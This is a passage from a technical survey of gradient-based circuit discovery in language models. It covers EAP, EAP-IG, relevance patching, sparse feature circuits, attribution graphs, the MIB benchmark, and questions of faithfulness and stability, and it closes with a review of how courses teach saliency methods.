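Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and real activation patching of each edge. To build a circuit, they started from the logits and repeatedly added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. They then removed every component that had no remaining input or output. They hoped to find circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, about 325 to 650, that would recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

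| Task | Example prompt | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" | Both gradient methods level off near 0.6; real patching on the logit difference quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both gradient methods exceed 0.8 but trail real patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
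| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP stays at zero until 1,000 edges; the other methods do far better |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" | EAP gets only halfway with 2,000 edges; EAP-IG does much better |

On subject-verb agreement, for example, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained so many heads without inputs that the clean-up step removed everything. EAP had scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer too low, while the other methods found it.

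On hypernymy, where the model has to name the category a thing belongs to, EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, but neither circuit from real patching did. That result is a little suspicious because a circuit can score well by omitting heads that hurt performance on the task, as Hanna and colleagues acknowledge. They rank edges by absolute score to keep such heads, but the method may have missed them anyway.

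The comparison on larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, left out real patching because it would have taken too much compute. EAP-IG did better wherever the two gradient methods differed clearly.

### Better circuits without better estimates

There is only weak evidence that EAP-IG succeeds because it estimates the effects of patches more accurately. Against real patches on the same edges, EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and the difference between the two was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Across all 32,491 edges, EAP's ranking agreed better with real patching than EAP-IG's did.

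EAP-IG is better than EAP at finding the edges that matter most for circuits. Its scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, always higher than EAP's, and its top 50 or so edges overlapped more with the top edges from real patching. Most other edges hardly matter, so their order has little effect on the circuit.

Blending may also help because it moves the whole model towards the corrupted prompt, whereas a real patch changes one edge and holds the rest of the clean run fixed. In the earlier toy model M = 3a₁ + a₁a₂, if a₁ and a₂ are embeddings, EAP-IG with many steps gives the same scores as correcting both components with one Hessian-vector product, −4.5 and −0.5. These scores are wrong for single patches but add up to the joint effect. A faithfulness test corrupts thousands of edges at once, so scores that divide up a joint effect may suit it better.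 This is a conjecture, and the IOI result is evidence against it, since exact scores for single edges gave the best circuit there.

Faithfulness can also show whether two tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuits for hypernymy and for capitals and countries share many components (their intersection divided by their union is 0.58). The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. A symmetric measure of overlap can't reveal this asymmetry, which probably arises because the hypernymy circuit is much larger.

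### Integrated gradients over learned features

Heads and MLP layers tend to do several unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them can be faithful and still hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

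x = Σ fᵢ vᵢ + constant + error

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on the current text. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its input vector has coordinates. The SAEs failed to capture 1 to 15% of the variance. The part of each vector they miss stays in the circuit as an error node, so the rewritten model computes exactly what the original did.

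Their clean and corrupted prompts differ in number, as in "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the measure compares the probabilities of "is" and "are". Plain attribution patching estimated most features well but underestimated the true effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore averaged gradients over ten points, as in integrated gradients. (Their printed formula omits the division by ten.)

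The path differs from EAP-IG's, which blends the embeddings and lets every later activation go wherever the model takes it. Marks and colleagues blend the activations at one site in the model, move them in a straight line from the corrupted to the clean values, and leave the earlier layers at their clean values. For example, let the embedding e go from 1 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one, with

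a = e² and M = a²

Suppose an input e produces an activation a = e², the metric is M = a², and the patch changes both e and a from 1 to 0. Patching a lowers M by 1. On a straight path for a, the gradient 2a averages 1, so the score is −1, which is exact. EAP-IG instead moves e in a straight line, so the same gradient equals 2e² and averages 2/3, giving a score of about −0.67. Taking more steps cannot remove this error because a does not move in a straight line.

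The more exact path takes more computation than EAP-IG because blending one site changes the activations of every later site, so each site needs its own set of runs. With three sites in each of six layers plus the embedding, ten steps per site take up to 190 backward passes per prompt pair. That number grows with the model's depth, while EAP-IG takes five passes at any depth. Hanna and colleagues applied the activation path to edges between heads and MLP layers and found circuits about as faithful as EAP-IG's.

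Marks and colleagues also measure faithfulness differently, replacing each activation outside the circuit with its average over the dataset rather than its value on a corrupted prompt. On their scale, a model with every activation set to its average scores zero. They exclude the first layers, which respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences. With these settings, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

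The gap is smaller than it looks because some of the 100 nodes are error nodes, each a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely damaged the circuits. Human raters did find the features easier to interpret than neurons, giving random features an average of 52.8 out of 100 and random neurons 32.6, though the raters were machine learning researchers, not a general sample.

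The most convincing evidence for these circuits is a practical use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. On balanced data, its accuracy was only 61.9%. They used attribution scores to find the circuit for its predictions, which narrowed a huge dictionary of features to a list short enough for a person to read. A person then picked out the features unrelated to the profession, and the researchers switched these off. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after they retrained the final classifier, which matches the 93.0% of a classifier trained on balanced data.

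### Replacing the gradient with an LRP coefficient

Integrated gradients takes more points because the gradient at a single point can mislead. LRP stays at one point and changes how the backward pass treats the nonlinear steps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues bring that idea to patching with relevance patching (RelP):

score = (a′ − a) · ρ

Here ρ is the LRP coefficient of the activation on the clean run, which is its relevance divided by its value. If LRP's 0-rule were the only rule applied, ρ would be the ordinary gradient and RelP would be attribution patching. RelP instead holds the denominators of normalisation layers and the gates of activation functions constant, and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two branches. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

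This can help with the GELU activation, x · Φ(x). The ordinary gradient is the slope of the curve at the clean value, whereas RelP holds Φ(x) at its clean value, so it uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to the clean point.

| Clean x | Corrupted x | True change in output | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.84 | −1.08 | −0.84 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
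| 1 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 0.84 |

RelP is exact when the corrupted value is zero, but the gradient can be more accurate when the patch moves away from zero. RelP also doesn't solve saturation in general. In M = 1 − ReLU(1 − a) at a = 2, the ReLU is off, so its gate is 0 and RelP gives the same useless score of 0 as EAP.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, with the two names swapped in the corrupted version. The table gives the Pearson correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

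| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
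| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP has a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The most striking gain is for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. The gain is small for attention outputs in most models, because attribution patching already does well there, and in GPT-2 Small the correlation falls slightly. Both methods do worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the table is weak evidence that they would work well on larger models.

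The pattern fits Kramár and colleagues' analysis of normalisation. Swapping the whole residual stream between two similar prompts should mostly rotate it without changing its length, so treating the normalisation denominator as constant should work better there than for a small patch to a single head's output. The first MLP layer also matters, because Nanda had found that linear estimates work badly for it in GPT-2 Small, where it acts like a second embedding, and RelP's estimates for it are much closer to real patching.

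A correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors. Scores that were all ten times too large would still correlate perfectly, and one very inaccurate layer can pull the correlation to zero even if the rest are accurate. The table is therefore better evidence that RelP can rank components than that it can estimate how much each one matters.

This test used no rule for attention, so RelP's backward pass went through the attention weights as usual, and a head could get credit for changing where a later head looks. In the same paper, RelP also found feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These were about as faithful as the circuits from integrated gradients with ten steps, and more faithful when the circuit consisted of neurons.

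*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* extended the neuron result to the larger Llama 3.1 8B and also held the attention weights constant. Marks and colleagues had defined neurons as the coordinates of each MLP layer's output, which no nonlinear function acts on individually. This paper instead used the values inside the layer, just after its activation function, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP gave better circuits than ten-step integrated gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, which closed the remaining gap to SAE features from MLP outputs. RelP didn't improve the circuits made of SAE features from the residual stream.

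In the reverse test, replacing only the neurons in the neuron circuits with their average values almost completely removed the model's ability to choose the right verb. Papers on circuits call this property "completeness", which is unrelated to completeness in the sense of scores adding up to the output.

These results make the case for SAE features weaker than it was in 2024, at least for this grammatical task. Neurons require no extra training and leave no error nodes. They may still be harder to label than SAE features, and faithfulness doesn't measure that.

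### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs also hold parts of the network constant, but for a different purpose. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built them in *Circuit Tracing* to show the steps a model takes to answer a particular prompt. The Anthropic team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of features that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The team trained versions for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

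For a given prompt, they replace the MLP layers with these features, add back whatever the features fail to reproduce as error nodes, and hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at the values they took on that prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is the derivative of t's input with respect to a_s while those parts stay constant. This is gradient × input for a feature, and no approximation error arises because the function is a straight line. For example, suppose t receives input from one feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5, another with activation 4 and weight −0.5, and an error node that contributes 0.4. The edges are 3, −2 and 0.4, and they add up to t's input, 1.4, before its activation function.

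LRP for transformers also holds attention weights and normalization denominators constant, so that relevance adds up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues do this so that the edges add up for each feature. In the MLP layers, RelP holds the gate of each original neuron constant, while Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with a transcoder's trained features. They estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. They note that the other steps of their method also work with ordinary neurons.

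Unlike EAP, the method needs no corrupted prompt, because its implicit baseline is a switched-off feature. The graph therefore shows everything that contributed to the answer, including parts that would have been the same for another answer. For example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that favour the right letter in the right position, and then to the output. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. The default settings typically remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by 20%.

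Software for building these graphs is now public. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the company's library works with popular open-weights models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interface for it, along with replications by researchers from several organisations.

Even when a graph's edges add up exactly, they describe the replacement model, and the original model may compute the same answer differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. When they perturbed features in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over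 further layers. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, and they suspect this is because the replacement model does not recompute its normalisation denominators.

### What frozen attention leaves out

As in LRP, treating attention weights as constants lets the scores trace the information a head copied, but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt". Earlier methods could find that connection, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs might count as a step backward here.

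The omission is worse when the decision is the whole task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues had to search by hand to find three features that seem to mark correct answers, and they confirmed by intervention that these features matter.

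Freezing attention would cause a similar gap on IOI. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing the queries of the name-mover heads, so they would lose most of their score if the name movers' attention weights were constant. The original RelP test left out the attention rule, which helps on this task but also lets the noise from the softmax back in. Researchers who use RelP have to decide whether they want to know only which information reached the output or also what directed the model to it.

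In the graph for a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model recognised the request and refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may answer a question because another feature suppressed the one that makes it say "I can't answer". Finding the suppressed feature takes a second prompt on which it is active, much like the corrupted prompt in patching.

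Ameisen and colleagues point out that an attention head's score for a position is the product of a query and a key, so one could attribute it to pairs of features, one at each position. With about 100 active features per position, each head would have about 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions.

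## How far can circuits found with gradients be trusted?

Papers on circuit discovery usually choose their own tasks, corrupted prompts and circuit sizes, so a faithfulness of 0.8 in one is hard to compare with 0.8 in another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a common test for these methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*).

### A common benchmark

The benchmark has four tasks. IOI and arithmetic (addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits) are well studied. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because hardly anyone had studied them. One consists of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt contains the answer, and the other is ARC, a collection of school science questions with an easy and a hard version. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Excluding models from tasks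 they can't do leaves 11 pairs of model and task.

Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, so all methods look for the same behaviour. Final scores come from a private test set, whose IOI prompts use names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness on the usual scale, where 1 matches the whole model, but they do it for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upward. They then plot faithfulness against size and summarise the curve in two ways:

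- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it favours methods that find the parts which help with the task.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, so it favours methods that reproduce the model's behaviour, including the parts that work against the right answer.

A method whose circuits always double the model's logit difference would have an excellent CPR of 2 and a terrible CMD of 1.

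Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because the size axis is linear in the number of edges. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% on. Its CMD is about 0.015, close to the best scores in the benchmark, although it fails at most of the sizes that Hanna and colleagues hoped for. A method that recovers nothing until the whole model is included scores 0.75, and random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75.

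Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG, with gradients averaged over blended embeddings, is best on average on both measures. It clearly beats plain EAP on CPR, winning on all 11 pairs. On CMD, EAP-IG averages 0.068 and EAP 0.075, but that gap comes from IOI on Qwen, where the scores are 0.02 and 0.15. Without that pair, EAP is slightly ahead. The version that blends activations at one site at a time is competitive on CMD but does poorly on the science questions with Llama.

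The benchmark also includes uniform gradient sampling (UGS), a form of mask optimisation. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the edge is corrupted, and trains these numbers so that the masked model keeps its predictions while using as few edges as possible. UGS scored 0.03 on IOI for both GPT-2 and Qwen, about the same as EAP-IG, but 0.20 on Qwen's multiple-choice task, where EAP-IG scored 0.08. UGS needs too much memory to run on the larger models.

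Exact patching of every edge was among the best methods on IOI with GPT-2, but it did surprisingly badly with Qwen, where its CMD was 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for it because it takes so long to run. They also point out that patching edges one at a time may not predict what happens when thousands of edges change together.

### A circuit known in advance

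The benchmark includes a fifth model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI through a circuit they had specified. Because they know the true edges, they can check directly whether a method ranks those edges above the others. They score each method by the area under the detection curve, as in the tests of ACDC and EAP.

| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 |
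| EAP, with average activations as the baseline | 0.78 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP, with corrupted activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 |

This ranking differs from the ranking by faithfulness. EAP with average activations comes second here, but on IOI with GPT-2 its CMD is 0.29, about ten times that of EAP with corrupted activations. The evidence covers only one task and one artificial model, so it can't settle which ranking is right, but it shows that a method can produce faithful circuits without being the best at finding the true edges.

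### Results submitted since

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, most of which build on EAP and EAP-IG.

One team's hybrid ensemble averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, a mask-optimisation method that starts from EAP-IG's scores. Another team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how edges are selected. It resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and assembled the circuit with an optimiser instead of a greedy search.

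The table covers the three pairs on which all these methods ran.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
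| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| EAP-IG with better edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

The ensemble does best on CPR, and the improved selection does best on CMD for IOI. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, and the gains in CMD are mostly a hundredth or two. Some gains don't carry over to other models. The improved selection did worse than EAP-IG on the multiple-choice task with Llama, scoring 0.45 against 0.14. The third team's method, which scores whole paths from input to output, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 but 0.57 with Qwen. Arad and colleagues didn't compare computing time, which matters when the differences are this small.

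A method's CPR and CMD scores evidently come from different circuits. For any one set of circuits, the two must add up to at least 1, but EAP's scores on IOI with Qwen add up to 0.41. The benchmark presumably ranks edges by signed score for one measure and by absolute score for the other.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Ablation is the general name for replacing activations in order to delete the information they carry. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit this way:

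| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Parts of the model | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features |
| What to replace | Whole components, single edges or whole paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, the average over a dataset, or the value from a corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Where | Inside the circuit, or everywhere else |

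Among seven well-known papers, no two made the same six choices. Changing these choices for published circuits often changed their faithfulness scores a great deal.

A circuit's measured faithfulness can change depending on whether one replaces the components or the edges outside it with their corrupted values. In a toy model, head A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and head B copies A's output. The logit difference is M = 2b − a, where a and b are the heads' outputs, so A raises M through B and lowers it directly. M is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If a circuit contains both heads and the edges from A to B and from B to the output, but not the direct edge from A to the output, replacing components changes nothing because both heads are in the circuit. M stays at 1 and the faithfulness is 1. Replacing edges corrupts the direct edge, so M and the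 faithfulness both rise to 2.

Wang and colleagues described their widely studied indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in terms of edges but tested it by replacing whole heads. That test leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads intact, including any that the circuit isn't supposed to need.

A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the heads outside it. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −2 on a corrupted prompt with the names swapped, and the circuit contains only one of them. If the other head's output is taken from the corrupted prompt, the logit difference is 2 − 2 = 0. If it is set to its average over both kinds of prompt, the logit difference is 2 + 0 = 2. Wang and colleagues report the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, which here would be 0% with the corrupted output and 50% with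 the average.

Mueller and colleagues divide by the distance from the fully ablated model, which gives 0.5 in both cases, since (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) equals (2 − 0)/(4 − 0). The two agree only because the effects of the toy heads add up. In a real transformer, each replacement value can put the later layers in a different state. For example, a zero also deletes whatever a head does on every prompt, while an average or a corrupted activation keeps it.

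Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform, so no single procedure is correct. The benchmark results of Mueller and colleagues fit this. They tested every circuit with corrupted activations, and the methods that had also used corrupted activations to find circuits did best. The researchers had expected this, since those methods search under nearly the same conditions as the test.

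*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues for the point that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Its software therefore reports six checks on a circuit instead of a single faithfulness score.

### Do other prompts give the same circuit?

Circuit discovery averages scores over a sample of prompts, so a different sample may give a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP, two forms of EAP-IG and the two-gradient average on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks. They resampled the prompts 100 times, paraphrased them, changed the corruption, and varied settings such as whether to take the mean or median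 of the scores.

For GPT-2 small on IOI, they also patched every edge on each prompt to measure its exact effect, and these effects varied widely between prompts. Gradient estimates added further variation, and choosing the top edges added more, so nearly every kind of change produced substantially different circuits. When they varied several settings at once on Greater-Than, no method gave consistently similar circuits.

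When a cut-off decides which edges belong to a circuit, small fluctuations in their measured effects can produce different circuits. Suppose corrupting an edge lowers the logit difference by 0.10 on half of 50 prompts and raises it by 0.06 on the other half, for an average effect of 0.02. If the circuit includes every edge with an average of at least 0.02, resampling the prompts removes this edge 44% of the time, and its average changes sign in about 3% of the samples. Thousands of edges near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit in this way. The shared task's filter for unstable signs targets such edges.

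Some of this variation is legitimate. If a model uses different heads for different sentences, an accurate method should report different effects, and a single circuit is then only an average over several mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the embeddings, which is harsher than their other changes because it can give a model inputs far from anything in its training data. But resampling prompts of the same kind is a mild test, and a paper shouldn't present a circuit that fails it as the circuit for the task. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample routinely and report how much their circuits overlap.

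Seth and colleagues claim the opposite, that EAP, EAP-IG and a related method give highly stable circuits when the data are resampled. Both claims may hold, because Seth's toolkit scores components or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compare sets of edges. A model has hundreds of components but tens of thousands of edges, and a head can stay in the circuit while its connections change.

*Beyond Patching* tries to remove the corrupted prompt as a source of variation. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, works as follows:

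1. Write several paraphrases of each prompt, and average the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights over them.
2. Collect these averages for the attention weights of one layer, or for its MLP weights, and use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of their total squared size.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share in those directions, multiplied by how well the gradients in that layer agree across prompts.

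The idea is that directions common to many prompts reflect the task, and the rest reflect wording. On twelve tasks with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the paper reports results as good as or better than those of EAP and its relatives. The ten highest-scoring heads on IOI all belonged to the hand-made circuit, though that circuit is itself an unreliable reference. The evaluation also still uses the corrupted prompt, since it replaces the top-ranked parts with corrupted activations and measures how far the output moves. And the score doesn't include a difference from a baseline, so it is closer to sensitivity than to contribution.

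### Consistent or specific

A circuit can be faithful and stable and still reveal little about the task if the same components appear for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with EAP-IG and RelP on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and ARC. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits, and did the same with individual MLP neurons.

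They measured reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, and a specificity gap. The gap is the drop in accuracy from setting a task's own circuit to zero, minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
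| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent across prompts but not specific to a task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons are specific, but the neurons change from prompt to prompt. Learned features behaved much like neurons in a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B.

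The make-up of the circuits explains much of this. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP layers among its 234 components, so a circuit of about 23 components that is almost all MLP layers must contain most of them, whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for the six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers.

The ablation may exaggerate the lack of specificity. EAP-IG scores a component by what changes between two similar prompts, but setting an MLP layer to zero removes everything it does. Li and Subramani got the same result with average activations, which weakens this objection. Replacing components with their values from each task's corrupted prompts would test it more directly. The circuits may also really share components, since general-purpose layers could well serve many tasks.

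In a comparison of EAP-IG and RelP, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index (their intersection divided by their union) of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had one of 0.56. If the circuits are of equal size, the two methods' circuits share about 37% of their components, and the EAP-IG circuits for the two tasks share about 72%.

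### Old problems and a better test

Circuits found with gradients share several faults with saliency maps. The corrupted prompt serves as the baseline, as the black image does for heatmaps, and a different choice changes the result. Circuits also vary with the prompts, just as heatmaps vary with tiny changes to a photograph. The true circuit is known only in models built for that purpose.

Circuits have an advantage over pixel heatmaps, however, because researchers can run them. Corrupted activations come from ordinary sentences, so researchers can test a circuit in the original model, without the retraining that ROAR needs. The test is still somewhat artificial, since mixing activations from two prompts puts the model in a state that no single prompt produces. But it measures what the network does under a stated intervention, which is more definite than what a pixel heatmap usually shows.

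People usually defend gradient scores on this basis, arguing that the scores only have to produce a short list for real interventions to check. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to produce such a list, and Kramár and colleagues included the passes needed for checking in each method's compute.

Much of the published work tests its circuits by intervening on the model, though the tests differ. Hanna and colleagues ran their circuits with everything else corrupted, and the benchmark does this for every method it ranks. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model to test their attribution graphs. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers. Removing the circuit usually did more damage than removing the random set, but for Boolean logic the difference was small, even though the same components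 recurred on most prompts. Without the random set, a drop in accuracy after removing the Boolean logic circuit could have been mistaken for evidence that the method had found the right components.

Refining the gradient scores with a slower method also helps in some cases. In the shared task, edge pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores raised CPR on IOI with GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.37 but left CMD almost unchanged on all three pairs.

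Exact patching, which checks edges one at a time, gave poor results on Qwen, so the whole circuit also has to be tested together. If the gradients missed an essential edge, the circuit's faithfulness falls, but the score doesn't show which of the thousands of discarded edges is needed.

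## How do textbooks and courses teach these methods?

Students usually first learn gradient attribution as a way to make image heatmaps, in a single chapter or lecture. Courses on language models apply the same methods to prompts and internal components, but most don't explain the connection to image heatmaps.

Typical introductions to heatmaps include Molnar's *Saliency Maps*, Bau's 2024 notes, and Sankaran's *Saliency Maps*, written for a University of Wisconsin course. Pastor's slides for the Politecnico di Torino, *Gradient-based explainability methods*, cover similar ground. In the table, "explains" means that the text gives a formula or recipe a student could implement.

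| Method | Molnar | Bau | Sankaran | Pastor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Explains | Explains | Explains | Explains |
| DeconvNet | Explains | Names | Omits | Omits |
| Gradient × input | Names | Omits | Explains | Explains |
| SmoothGrad | Explains | Names | Explains | Explains |
| Grad-CAM | Explains | Explains | Names | Explains |
| LRP | Names | Names | Omits | Omits |
| Integrated gradients | Names | Explains | Explains | Explains |
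| Attribution patching | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |

LRP is the clearest gap in the teaching material. Molnar mentions it once, in a list of what a software package can do, and Bau includes it in a list of methods that need a single backward pass. LRP is harder to fit into a lecture than the other methods because it is a family of rules, and the user has to choose one for each layer. Students can learn it from the 2019 overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, a chapter in a volume on explainable AI that Samek co-edited. The gap matters more than it did a few years ago, since AttnLRP and relevance patching have revived the rules for language models.

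Molnar presents integrated gradients only as an example of a wider class of methods, which divide the difference between two predictions among the pixels. He doesn't explain how to compute the scores. Bau gives integrated gradients the most space and proves completeness in one sentence, by noting that the sum over all pixels is an ordinary line integral.

General deep learning textbooks cover the topic more briefly. Bishop and Bishop's *Deep Learning* (2024) teaches Grad-CAM in a short section on saliency maps in its chapter on convolutional networks.

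### Corrections to the explanations

Molnar and Pastor both introduce the vanilla gradient as the derivative of the loss, although their formulas use the class score, as Simonyan and colleagues did. The two derivatives give different maps. With two classes and the usual loss −log p, where p is the probability of class 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel x is

∂L/∂x = −(1 − p) · (∂S₁/∂x − ∂S₂/∂x)

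Suppose p = 0.9 and raising x by one unit would raise S₁ by 3 and S₂ by 1. The score gradient is 3, but the loss gradient is −0.1 × 2 = −0.2. The loss gradient is negative because evidence for the class lowers the loss. A pixel that raised both scores equally would have a loss gradient of zero.

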